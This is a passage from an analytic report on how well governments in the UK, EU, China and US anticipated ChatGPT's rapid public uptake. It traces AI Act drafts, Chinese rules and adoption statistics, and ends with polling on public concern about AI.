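The AI Council (2023) met again on 26 April, this time with the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose. An official reported that the taskforce would have an initial £100 million. The minutes do not mention the memo.

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who became the taskforce's chair that summer, told the Lords that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had "one lone researcher" with a background in machine learning, who had left a doctorate to advise the secretary of state. Lawrence, who appeared alongside him, said he felt "a little annoyed" by talk of missing expertise, because he had been working with the government for seven years. These accounts can both be accurate, because a government can have leading specialists on its committees and almost none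 in the offices where officials draft policy. The effect of the committees' advice then depends on someone in those offices understanding why it is important.

The AI Council's second briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), named three features that set the new models apart from earlier AI. The December memo had already included two of them, the models' broad capabilities and the resources needed to build them. The third, which the Council had not listed in December, was accessibility, meaning "the ease with which users can interact" with the models. By April, the Council thought this was behind much of the excitement.

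The Council still wrote about national security, but it also added the risks of job losses, loss of privacy and people trusting convincing answers too readily, and it cited new guidance on the subject from the Department for Education. It repeated its passage about tutors who give accurate answers, while noting elsewhere that the models' plausible answers were not necessarily accurate or reliable. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, so the Council had new capabilities to consider too. But it had already understood the technology in December, and most of what it added in April concerned the public's use of it.

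### Why the warnings were about hostile actors

CSET studies national security and the Middlebury centre studies terrorism, so their researchers concentrated on those threats. They left out pupils and office workers for that reason, not because they expected such people to avoid the technology. Interference in the 2016 US election also gave them a ready example of harm whose culprits and methods were known. CSET followed its study of GPT-3 with a series on AI and disinformation campaigns, and OODA Loop's *CSET Releases Part II of Series* reported the second part. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the Risks of Language Model Deepfakes to Democracy* included foreign content farms posing as American news outlets among the possible users of language models.

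OpenAI's restrictions on access to GPT-3 made this focus more reasonable than it looks now. While the company was vetting every application built on the model, a pupil could not easily use it for homework, but a foreign intelligence service could build its own. The researchers expected trouble from somebody copying GPT-3 or getting around the restrictions, and may have been wrong to overlook that OpenAI could relax them whenever it liked.

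An official who had read all this advice before December 2022 would have been fairly well prepared for ChatGPT's capabilities. But the official would have expected the first political crisis over machine-written text to involve Russian trolls in an election, and would have had no reason from the advice to alert the education ministry.

One group did ask about public access. In October 2021, 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy met to discuss how language models might change propaganda, and their discussion informed *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. One of the unknowns it identifies is when easy-to-use tools for generating text will become publicly available, a concern because such tools would allow more people to become propagandists. The report came out in January 2023, more than a month after ChatGPT opened to the public.

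## What lawmakers in the EU, China and the US had already drafted

People drafting a law, unlike advisers giving warnings, have to decide which programs it covers and who must do what. Legal drafts are also dated, so they are good evidence of what officials had in mind before and after ChatGPT's release. By the end of November 2022, both the European Union and China had addressed question-answering programs in legal texts. China had decided to regulate them, while EU governments had first decided not to and had then partly reversed that decision.

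### The AI Act as first proposed

The EU's AI Act left the longest record of drafts, because several institutions work on each EU law. The European Commission proposes a law. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected European Parliament each adopt a position on it. The three then negotiate a final text in meetings called trilogues. Member states take six-month turns holding the Council presidency, which drafts compromises for the others to discuss.

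The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* on 21 April 2021. It proposed banning a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" uses in areas such as education, immigration and critical infrastructure. Other systems would face few duties or none.

A system's class depended on its "intended purpose", an idea from product safety law. This works well for a program that ranks job applicants, since a regulator can ask what happens when it ranks them badly, but poorly for GPT-3, which was ten months old by then and had no particular purpose. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) attributes the mismatch to path dependence. The Commission had set out its approach in a white paper in February 2020, before GPT-3 was public, and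 then kept to it.

The Commission proposed only one rule for chatbots, that people should know they were talking to a machine. People who used AI to make realistic fake pictures, sound or video would have to disclose it, but this rule did not cover text. The law would therefore not have helped a school find out whether a pupil or a program had written an essay.

The Commission had considered uptake in one respect, by including how far a system "has been used or is likely to be used" among the criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list. But it could add only uses within eight listed areas, so rapid uptake of a chatbot with no stated purpose would not have counted. The Commission still described the framework as "comprehensive and future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices".

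### The objections of August 2021

Researchers told the Commission about the gap within four months. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal*, named GPT-3 as an example of the increasingly general systems that other companies would adapt for particular jobs. They wrote that if a company tuned a general language model to help with decisions in law or healthcare, the proposal left it unclear whether that company or the model's developer had to meet the requirements. They urged the Commission to deal with this "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market".

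Clarke and his co-authors, most of them at Cambridge, also came close to describing how people would use ChatGPT. They noted that personal digital assistants could give people important financial, legal or medical advice, which none of the eight areas seemed to cover. Such assistants might also promote some products or ideologies over others, which could harm a society without measurably harming any one person. Clarke's group did not predict when people would use these assistants or how many would, but it considered ordinary users, unlike most of the security researchers that year.

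The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, responded with its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021. According to a published reading note, the paper also used GPT-3 as an example, because the model often linked Muslims with violence in its sentences.

### Slovenia's exemption

That November, the draft gained a separate part on general-purpose AI, the EU's term for AI that can serve many purposes. The Slovenian presidency explained in the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021) that this was because the developer of such a system might have little or no influence over whether another company's product built on it obeyed the law.

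Slovenia, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, proposed exempting the developers of general-purpose systems. The Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November, a year and a day before ChatGPT's release, described these as systems able to perform "generally applicable functions", such as translation and question answering. Selling or using such a system would not, by itself, bring anyone under the Act. A company that gave the system a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated product, would take on the duties, and the original developer would only have to cooperate "as appropriate".

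If a start-up had used GPT-3 to screen job applicants, it would have been responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen. OpenAI would have had to help, but nobody had defined how much.

Slovenia also added "generative AI systems" to the draft's definition of AI, and gave text, video and images as examples of what they produce. Governments had therefore written down both of the ideas that people later associated with ChatGPT, a general-purpose system and a generator of text, a full year before ChatGPT. General-purpose AI reached the top level on the scale of written, weighted and acted on, because a decision followed, which was not to regulate it.

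It is unclear how the exemption would have applied to ChatGPT. The Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* interpreted it as excluding all general-purpose systems from the law. But a chatbot's purpose is conversation, and the draft still included a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, so OpenAI might have had to meet only that duty.

### The French and Czech texts

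Lobbying against the exemption began quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* of March 2022 put general-purpose systems first among its ten subjects. The institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, published that May, cited OpenAI's post about the hundreds of applications that developers had built on GPT-3. It also relayed an argument from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, that the exemption could stifle innovation.

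France held the presidency by then, and on 13 May it reversed the Slovenian approach. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) replaced the exemption with duties for any general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose. Developers would have to manage these systems' risks, check their data, test their accuracy and security, and keep technical documentation for ten years. They would also have to give other companies the information they needed to comply.

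These requirements had two large exceptions. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt. A larger developer was also exempt if it ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. If it noticed "statistically significant trends" of misuse, it had to act.

This opt-out would have been hard to apply to a product like ChatGPT. OpenAI could have told users not to mark exams or select staff with the chatbot, but many people would have done so anyway. Whether the exclusion counted would then have depended on what OpenAI should have expected the public to do, which is hard to establish before anyone has used the product. The clause was much more workable when OpenAI had a few hundred business customers and reviewed their applications one by one.

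Member states discussed the French text on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. In June, Shrishak and Uuk still complained in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022) that the Council's draft failed to address the harms of general-purpose systems. Their article opened with Meta's release of a large language model to researchers, and it brought the argument to newspaper readers as well as officials.

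The Czech presidency, which began in July, kept the principle that some high-risk requirements should apply but left the Commission to work out the details later through implementing acts. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, this avoided a clash between member states with diverging views. On 25 October, ten civil society groups backed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for firmer duties. The letter argued that only a handful of companies, all with ample resources, made such systems, as quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

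The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The think tank Open Future notes that the provisions on general-purpose AI had not changed since the Czech draft of late September. Six days was far too short to reopen a compromise among 27 governments, so the position records what they thought before the release and doesn't show whether ChatGPT impressed ministers. In its press release of 6 December, the Council still said it hoped to "boost innovation and uptake" of AI.

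### What changed after the release

The European Parliament had moved more slowly than the Council, so it could take ChatGPT into account. The position it adopted on 14 June 2023 included rules for foundation models. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and involve independent experts. Developers of models that generate content would also have to disclose that the content was machine-generated, design the models not to produce illegal material, and publish summaries of the copyrighted works used to train them.

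The main legal change was that these duties applied to the model itself, regardless of its use, so a developer could no longer avoid them by forbidding high-risk uses.

| Date | Text | What the maker of a general-purpose system or model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | Nothing specific; duties followed from the intended purpose |
| November 2021 | Slovenian compromise | Nothing, unless it gave the system a regulated purpose |
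| May 2022 | French compromise | Meet some high-risk requirements if high-risk use was possible, with an opt-out |
| September to December 2022 | Czech compromise, then the Council's position | Much the same, with the details left to the Commission |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Assess and reduce risks in every foundation model, with extra duties for generative ones |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Document every model; test and secure the most capable ones |

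Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after what *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls an "unprecedented 36-hour negotiation marathon". General-purpose AI was among the most disputed subjects. Under the final rules, providers must document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of free and open-source models have lighter duties. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, report serious incidents and protect it against attack.

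A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. GPT-3, the model that first worried the Cambridge researchers, needed about $3 \times 10^{23}$, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The law also treats uptake as a sign of danger. The Commission may consider a model's reach, including how many registered users it has, and presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it.

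Another small change was the explicit mention of direct use. In 2022 the French presidency defined a general-purpose system as one that "may be used in a plurality of contexts" and built into other AI systems. The final definition includes the phrase "both for direct use as well as for integration in other AI systems". The French wording did not rule out direct use, but later drafters thought it important enough to mention.

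The Council's definition of December 2022 still included "generative AI systems", but the Parliament's of June 2023 dropped both that phrase and the word "content", according to the table of definitions in Boine and Rolnick's paper. EU lawmakers had moved machine-written text to a different article and made the rules on it much stricter, so the deletions don't show that they lost interest in it after ChatGPT.

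### Whether ChatGPT caught the legislators out

Volpicelli's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Politico, March 2023) reported that ChatGPT was sending European rulemakers "back to the drawing board". It mentions two German members of the European Parliament who gave speeches drafted by the chatbot to argue for reining it in. Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers realised after ChatGPT's release that there was a significant gap, and decided late in the process to add provisions on general-purpose AI.

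They are wrong on that point, because the Council had been drafting such provisions for a year. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* made the same objection to Politico at the time. Gstrein and colleagues are more careful and describe what this report calls adoption surprise. They write that it was the "popularity" of ChatGPT and similar systems that surprised EU legislators in 2023, and they cite an estimate of 100 million monthly users that January.

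Risto Uuk, one of the critics of June 2022, disputes the Politico version in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026). He argues that his organisation and others had identified the gap in August 2021, that successive presidencies worked on it, and that ChatGPT "made it politically impossible to ignore". He concedes that the Commission's proposal did not fully anticipate how capable general-purpose models would become.

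Uuk has an interest in this account. He is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which lobbied on these provisions, and he helped to shape them. His account, in which campaigners found the gap early and institutions then closed it, reflects well on both. He is also generous to the Slovenian presidency, crediting it with suggesting that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment but not mentioning that this treatment was an exemption.

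The dates, however, come from Council papers that officials wrote at the time, with no reason to flatter the institute, and they support him on the main point. Governments in the Council knew by November 2021 that some general systems could answer questions and generate text, and they debated the legal problem repeatedly before ChatGPT was released.

The Council showed no urgency about that problem and did not picture the public as users. Its provisions covered a chain of companies, from the model's developer to a business that adapted it for a regulated use. The British department that named GPT-3 in a footnote in July 2022 had assumed the same chain. The EU's drafting fits what the uptake claim predicts, and it is stronger evidence than silence in a foresight report because the drafters were trying to describe how such systems would reach people.

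Comparing the December 2022 and June 2023 texts also means comparing the Council with the Parliament, which might have wanted stricter rules even without ChatGPT. In December 2023 the Council accepted duties on the models themselves, which it had not asked for a year earlier, but by then GPT-4 had come out too. ChatGPT's user numbers cannot explain a rule that classes models by the computing power used in training, which is a response to fears about capability.

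### China's rules on deep synthesis

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on "deep synthesis", a term that covers deepfakes and much else, on 28 January 2022. The regulator and two ministries signed the final version, the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. They published it on 11 December, and it took effect on 10 January 2023.

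The rules define deep synthesis as the use of generative algorithms to make text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, and list question-and-answer dialogue among the examples. Providers must conspicuously label the output of any service that imitates a person in conversation or writing and might mislead the public. They must also verify users' identities, check users' inputs and the service's outputs, and prevent the spread of fake news. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities.

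On paper, China had binding rules for a public chatbot before ChatGPT was released. The EU was still negotiating its equivalent rules, which would not apply for years. The Chinese regulator also had services for the general public in mind from the start. It had seen how fast people could take up a synthesis tool in 2019, when Zao, an app that put users' faces into film scenes, quickly reached the top of the country's download charts.

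The rules' mention of dialogue is firm evidence that the regulator knew machines could converse, but much weaker evidence that it expected them to converse as well as ChatGPT soon did. Chinese users had been chatting with Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot, since 2014, so an official could have listed question-and-answer programs in 2022 simply because they were already common.

### Why China wanted a second set of rules

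On 11 April 2023, three months after the deep synthesis rules took effect, the same regulator published draft rules on generative AI. In July, it and six other government bodies issued the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which applied from 15 August. The measures covered services offered to the public in China that generate text, images, sound or video. The deep synthesis rules already covered nearly all of these services.

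Much of what the measures added concerned the model and its developer. Developers had to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information where the law requires it. They had to give clear instructions to the people who label training data, as OpenAI's contractors had done for InstructGPT. Providers became responsible, as producers, for the content their services generated. If illegal material appeared, they had to remove it and correct the model, for instance by further training. They also had to keep children from becoming dependent on the service. For labelling generated content, the measures referred back to the deep synthesis rules.

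These additions suggest why the older rules no longer seemed enough. Those rules were written around deepfakes, where a user wants to deceive somebody and a company supplies the tool. But when a user asks a chatbot an innocent question about politics, the model writes the answer. A government that controls public speech will want to know what the model learned and who is responsible for what it writes, and a label marking the answer as machine-made doesn't show either.

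The timing suggests that ChatGPT prompted the second set of rules. OpenAI did not offer the chatbot in China, but it was famous there, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented a rival called Ernie Bot in March 2023. The regulator had known for more than a year that programs could generate text and hold a dialogue, so simply being unaware of the capability cannot explain why it wrote more rules. It may have been responding to better answers on a wider range of subjects, and to the prospect of several large companies offering them to everybody at once.

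The Chinese government also had to weigh control against keeping up with American firms. In the April draft, the regulator wanted generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final version asked providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it excluded research and systems not offered to the public.

### The American Blueprint

The United States was not preparing a comparable law. In 2020, Congress had passed an act to support research on detecting the output of generative adversarial networks, which were then commonly used to make fake images. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Democrats introduced in February 2022 and which did not pass, would have made companies assess automated systems that affect important decisions, such as those about housing or credit. Its sponsors were mainly concerned with programs that judge people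 rather than programs that generate text.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights addresses the same concern. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published it on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. It is non-binding guidance that sets out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of a human alternative. Its dozens of real examples include a hospital model that gave poor warnings of sepsis and hiring tools that disadvantaged women. None involves a language model that writes text on request, although GPT-3 had been available to any American developer for almost a year.

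The office cited chatbots as a success, praising customer service departments that let an automated program answer routine questions and pass difficult ones to a person. Its example about images was closer to the events of that winter. Among the harms of unsafe AI, it listed software that makes people in photographs appear naked, and it noted that apps now let users without technical skills make such pictures.

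## Whether the speed of public uptake could have been foreseen

The advisers and lawmakers who had written about text generators by November 2022 did not estimate how many ordinary people would use them. They can fairly be faulted for this only if people took up ChatGPT as quickly as they remember and someone who looked beforehand could have predicted it.

### The first two months

OpenAI said ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its launch. Fortune (2023) reported two months later that its growth had defied expectations that it would fizzle out. The better-known figure, 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, is an outside estimate that analysts at the Swiss bank UBS gave on 1 February. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) spread the claim that no consumer application had ever grown faster. UBS relied "in part" on data from Similarweb,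 which estimates website traffic, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*.

Taken at face value, the two figures imply a hundredfold rise in the 57 days from 5 December to 31 January:

$$\log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ doublings}, \qquad \frac{57 \text{ days}}{6.6} \approx 8.6 \text{ days per doubling}$$

The calculation is shaky because the figures count different things. OpenAI's million was the number of people who had signed up since the launch, while UBS estimated monthly users. Similarweb's daily figures also don't fit a steady doubling every eight or nine days, which would have increased use about twelvefold from one month to the next. Similarweb counted about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, a little more than double the December level. Most of the rapid growth must have come in the first weeks.

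The same data show that most people used the chatbot lightly. Thirteen million visitors a day over 31 days comes to about 400 million daily visits, or an average of four days each for 100 million people. Many presumably came out of curiosity.

In the same week, *The New York Times* reported a much lower estimate of more than 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day, citing two people with knowledge of the figures. The statistics website Exploding Topics also gives 30 million weekly users for January 2023. Similarweb may have counted one person on a phone and a laptop as two, or included people whom the overloaded site turned away. With 30 million users instead of 100 million, the doubling time is nearly twelve days, which is still extraordinarily fast.

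A March 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, provides an independent check on the January estimates. It found that 14 per cent of American adults, or roughly 36 million people, had tried ChatGPT within fifteen weeks of its launch. Whichever January estimate is right, tens of millions of people had tried the chatbot before most governments had issued any guidance on it.

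### Use since then

The best evidence on American use comes from a nationally representative survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which asks people aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI at work or elsewhere. Their first result, reported in Harvard's student newspaper by Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024), was that 39.4 per cent did. The internet had reached 20 per cent after two years, and personal computers after three. But a household in 1984 had to buy a computer, whereas ChatGPT's users already owned one, so the comparison reflects easier adoption as well as the product's appeal.

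*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by Deming and OpenAI's economists, found that about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted the chatbot by July 2025. A program sorted a sample of conversations by subject, without researchers reading them, and nearly 80 per cent were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Private use grew faster than use for work, from 53 per cent of messages to more than 70. The early users were an unusual group, since about 80 per cent of those active each week in early 2023 had typically male names, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). By July 2025 adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages.

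Figures for 2026 vary a good deal with the question.

| Survey | Who was asked | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Americans aged 18 to 64, third quarter of 2024 | Any use of generative AI | 44.6% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | The same group, second quarter of 2026 | Any use of generative AI | 61.8% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Using AI chatbots | 49% |
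| Edison Research | US adults, February 2026 | Using an AI platform in the past week | 52% |
| Edison Research | US adults, May 2026 | Using an AI platform in the past week | 65% |

The first two rows come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, which gives a higher figure for 2024 than they first published. Pew's total appears in Windows Report's *AI Goes Mainstream as 49% of U.S. Adults Use Chatbots*, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) gives the sample size, 5,119 adults. Edison's results, from PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026), are hard to reconcile with Pew's, because weekly users cannot outnumber all users. The polling firms evidently differ in what they call AI or in whom they reach. A safe estimate for early 2026 is that around half of American adults use AI.

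OpenAI's own totals are larger and harder to check. According to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave figures of 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. That is three doublings in 23 months, or one about every eight months, compared with one every eight to twelve days at the start. The company now claims 1.2 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in the study by Chatterji and colleagues, which acknowledges that people can be counted more than once if they have several accounts or use several devices without logging in. Logged-out use does not affect the launch figures, because everyone needed an account then.

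### Earlier products that caught on

ChatGPT was not the first generative AI product to attract the public. Five others had published figures by the time it opened.

| Product | What it does | Opened | Use reported before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Chatbot companion | 2017 | Half a million downloads in April 2020 |
| AI Dungeon | Text adventure game run by a language model | December 2019 | About 1.5 million players within roughly a year |
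| GitHub Copilot | Suggests computer code | Preview in June 2021, on sale in June 2022 | 1.2 million preview users; 400,000 subscribers in its first month on sale |
| DALL-E 2 | Draws pictures from descriptions | April 2022 by invitation, to everyone on 28 September | 1.5 million users in late September, 3 million in early November |
| Stable Diffusion | Draws pictures; free to download | August 2022 | A million registered users on its developer's website by mid-October |

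Most of these numbers come from the companies, and they mix downloads, sign-ups and active users. AI Dungeon is the most informative example for text. Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University in Utah, built it on GPT-2, and within days so many players were downloading the model's huge file that the cost forced his team to find another way to distribute it. People played it for fun even though GPT-2 was much worse than GPT-3.5 and produced a lot of nonsense. Replika showed that some people wanted a program to talk to, especially during a lockdown.

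The picture generators were the closest precedent for ChatGPT's uptake in December 2022. Few of their users needed the pictures for work. They typed a sentence, got something surprising, and posted it for their friends to see. The number of people using OpenAI's DALL-E 2 doubled in about five weeks after the company dropped the waiting list. An official who followed these products in October 2022 had good reason to ask what would happen if OpenAI offered the public a text generator in the same way.

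But the official would have had about two months. Nobody writing a national strategy in 2021 could have known about DALL-E 2's users, and the products available then had at most a couple of million. The one exception was Xiaoice, a chatbot in China that had 660 million users, according to Microsoft researchers writing in 2018. It ran inside messaging apps that people already had, and the total probably included many people who had tried it only once. Even so, it had reached hundreds of millions of people four years before ChatGPT.

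### Chatbots that did not catch on

Other companies had also put language models on the open web, and the public mostly ignored them. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to Americans on 5 August 2022. It was free, could search the internet, and had 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. Within a few days Meta had collected 70,000 conversations. Journalists wrote about how easily it could be led to insult Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and then interest faded. Yann LeCun later said that BlenderBot was boring because Meta had made it safe.

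Meta tried again on 15 November 2022 with Galactica, a model trained on about 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other documents to help researchers write summaries and articles. Scientists quickly got it to produce confident nonsense, including an encyclopaedia entry on the history of bears in space, and Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days. ChatGPT, released two weeks later, made the same kind of mistake but became popular anyway. Part of the reason was surely that Meta had presented Galactica as a scientific tool, while OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and listed its faults.

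Character.AI, a start-up founded by former Google researchers, is the hardest case to explain away. It opened its chatbots to everyone in September 2022, and *The Washington Post* reported hundreds of thousands of interactions in the first three weeks. That was respectable for a start-up but far short of the million users ChatGPT gained in five days.

These cases weaken the argument that the public was bound to rush to any free chatbot. ChatGPT was much more useful than BlenderBot, but an outsider could hardly have ranked these systems before trying them. In the last week of November 2022, the most recent evidence about public language models was Galactica's failure.

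### What the record of earlier apps would have predicted

Forecasters have a standard way to combine such cases, called reference-class forecasting. They collect similar past projects, use the spread of outcomes as the starting estimate, and then adjust for what is special about the current project. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, after finding that people who reason only from the details of their own case tend to be overconfident. The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a method for estimating the cost of railways and roads. Britain's Department for Transport has used it since 2004, so at least one government knew the technique before ChatGPT was released.

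Whether ChatGPT's uptake looks foreseeable depends largely on which products it is compared with, and the natural comparison is with popular consumer apps. Bhaimiya's *Fastest-growing consumer app in history* reports UBS's figures for how long three of them took to reach 100 million monthly users: nine months for TikTok, two and a half years for Instagram and four and a half for Spotify. At TikTok's pace, ChatGPT would have reached that mark at the end of August 2023, at Instagram's in May 2025 and at Spotify's in May 2027. All three dates are far later than when it actually did, even though the comparison is already biased towards speed because it includes only successful apps, and most apps never reach a million users.

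The record of free public text generators is even more discouraging. Of four examples, TalktoTransformer, BlenderBot, Galactica and Character.AI, none became a mass product in its first weeks. A crude rule from the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which puts the chance of success on the next try at $(0+1)/(4+2)$, or one in six. That is too generous for a hit on ChatGPT's scale, because the imaginary cases start the estimate at even odds. Still, four failures do not justify treating the next attempt as hopeless.

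Viral products are a third class, and they include real precedents. *Pokémon Go*, a phone game released in July 2016, had 500 million downloads after two months, so UBS's claim of a record holds only if games don't count. Wordle, a free word puzzle on a plain web page, went from 90 players on 1 November 2021 to 300,000 on 2 January 2022. Its player count doubled about every five days, faster than ChatGPT's by the UBS figures, though from a tiny base. Players spread it by posting their results, much as people later posted their conversations with ChatGPT.

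Any estimate of how quickly the public would take up ChatGPT should have been raised to account for growth in the number of people online. When Facebook opened in 2004, fewer than a billion people used the internet, so 100 million users would have been more than a tenth of them. By 2022 about 5.3 billion people were online, and 100 million was under 2 per cent. Most people online by then also had phones, fast connections and social media where they could tell others about a new product.

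A careful forecaster in October 2022 might therefore have expected a free OpenAI chatbot to attract a few million users in two months, as DALL-E 2 had, with perhaps a 5 per cent chance of tens of millions. The 5 per cent is a judgement, and 1 or 10 could also be defended. At those odds, a rush of users would have been a wild card, which is the kind of event foresight units are supposed to collect.

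### What OpenAI expected

The people who built ChatGPT expected far fewer users than it attracted. OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in *The Atlantic*. John Schulman, a co-founder who led the work on the model, told *MIT Technology Review* in March 2023 that he had expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public. His colleague Sandhini Agarwal said staff worked with the models so much that they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders.

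Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the reaction ChatGPT received. He also said that the model had been available through the API for about ten months and that he had thought somebody else would build a chatbot on it. He apparently thought the product was obvious and misjudged only how much the public wanted it.

The rest of the record is consistent with these recollections, although they were made in hindsight and claiming surprise suits a company later accused of recklessness. OpenAI's launch post was modest, and in the first weeks the service regularly ran out of capacity and turned people away. OpenAI would have arranged more computers if it had expected a million users in a week.

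### Whether the maker's surprise excuses governments

If OpenAI did not foresee the rush, even with the model and years of customer data, it seems unreasonable to expect a civil servant with neither to have done so. This is a convincing defence against the charge of not predicting the uptake in December 2022. Nobody has produced a dated public forecast that got the first two months right, and it is hard to see what information a government had that would have improved on the OpenAI employees' bets.

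Even with three years of its own user data, OpenAI misjudged the timing of uptake again, this time by overestimating how fast ChatGPT would grow. It hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

The defence fails if governments are accused of having no plan for the possibility. A scenario describes what would happen if an event occurred, without predicting when. Before 1973, Pierre Wack's planners at the oil company Shell took managers through what a sharp rise in the oil price would mean for the business, though they did not know when one would come. A scenario for AI could have been one paragraph in which a company puts a program that writes competent essays on a free website, and a tenth of older pupils use it within one school term. Without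 knowing the date, an education ministry could then have asked which coursework would still be worth setting and drafted a letter to schools.

The size of OpenAI's error also matters less than it seems. Altman's guess and the highest bet were both too low by a factor of ten. At the early pace, the number of users grew tenfold in four to six weeks, so a ministry that planned for a tenth of the actual users would have been about a month behind. This assumes that a less popular chatbot would have kept growing, which is uncertain, since BlenderBot did not. But even if a chatbot had stopped at ten million users, many teachers would have received machine-written homework.

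OpenAI's employees were also trying to predict how many people would use ChatGPT in a week, which is a different question from the one a ministry should ask. They had no particular reason to think about coursework, unlike an education ministry, which had already dealt with calculators, Wikipedia and companies that sell essays. The ministry knew that pupils adopt whatever saves them work, and that knowledge was as relevant to ChatGPT's uptake as anything known inside OpenAI.

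A government could have written a scenario of rapid public uptake in 2020, after GPT-3. But a foresight unit can write a hundred scenarios, and a department will spend time only on the few to which the unit gives weight. Before 2022 there was little evidence for giving this one much weight: a popular game, a companion app, a Chinese chatbot and many demonstrations that the public had ignored. The picture generators made the case much stronger, but their user numbers came out between July and November 2022, when most of the strategies and draft laws were already written. That left only a few months before ChatGPT's release in which the evidence would have justified giving the scenario priority.

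## How governments' attention changed after the release

ChatGPT's user numbers don't measure whether people thought AI mattered politically. Showing that AI's political salience came as a surprise requires separate evidence, preferably polls and counts that measured the same thing before and after November 2022.

### Polls, parliaments and risk rankings

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results for every year. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

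| Year | All adults | Aged 18 to 29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 59% |

Pew draws its panel from a random sample of home addresses. It questioned 11,201 people in the summer of 2023 and 3,488 in June 2026, so a change of a point or two means little, but the 14-point jump in 2023 is far too large to be chance. The 2022 poll took place in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot already had more than a million users. Concern was only a point higher than the year before, and the jump came over the following eight months.

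Most public concern about AI did not come from personal experience. Pew found in July 2023 that only 18 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, so at least a third of adults were mainly concerned about AI without having tried its most famous product. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) found that concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard only a little. Concern among older people, who used chatbots least, rose quickly and then levelled off, while concern among people under 30 was still rising in 2026.

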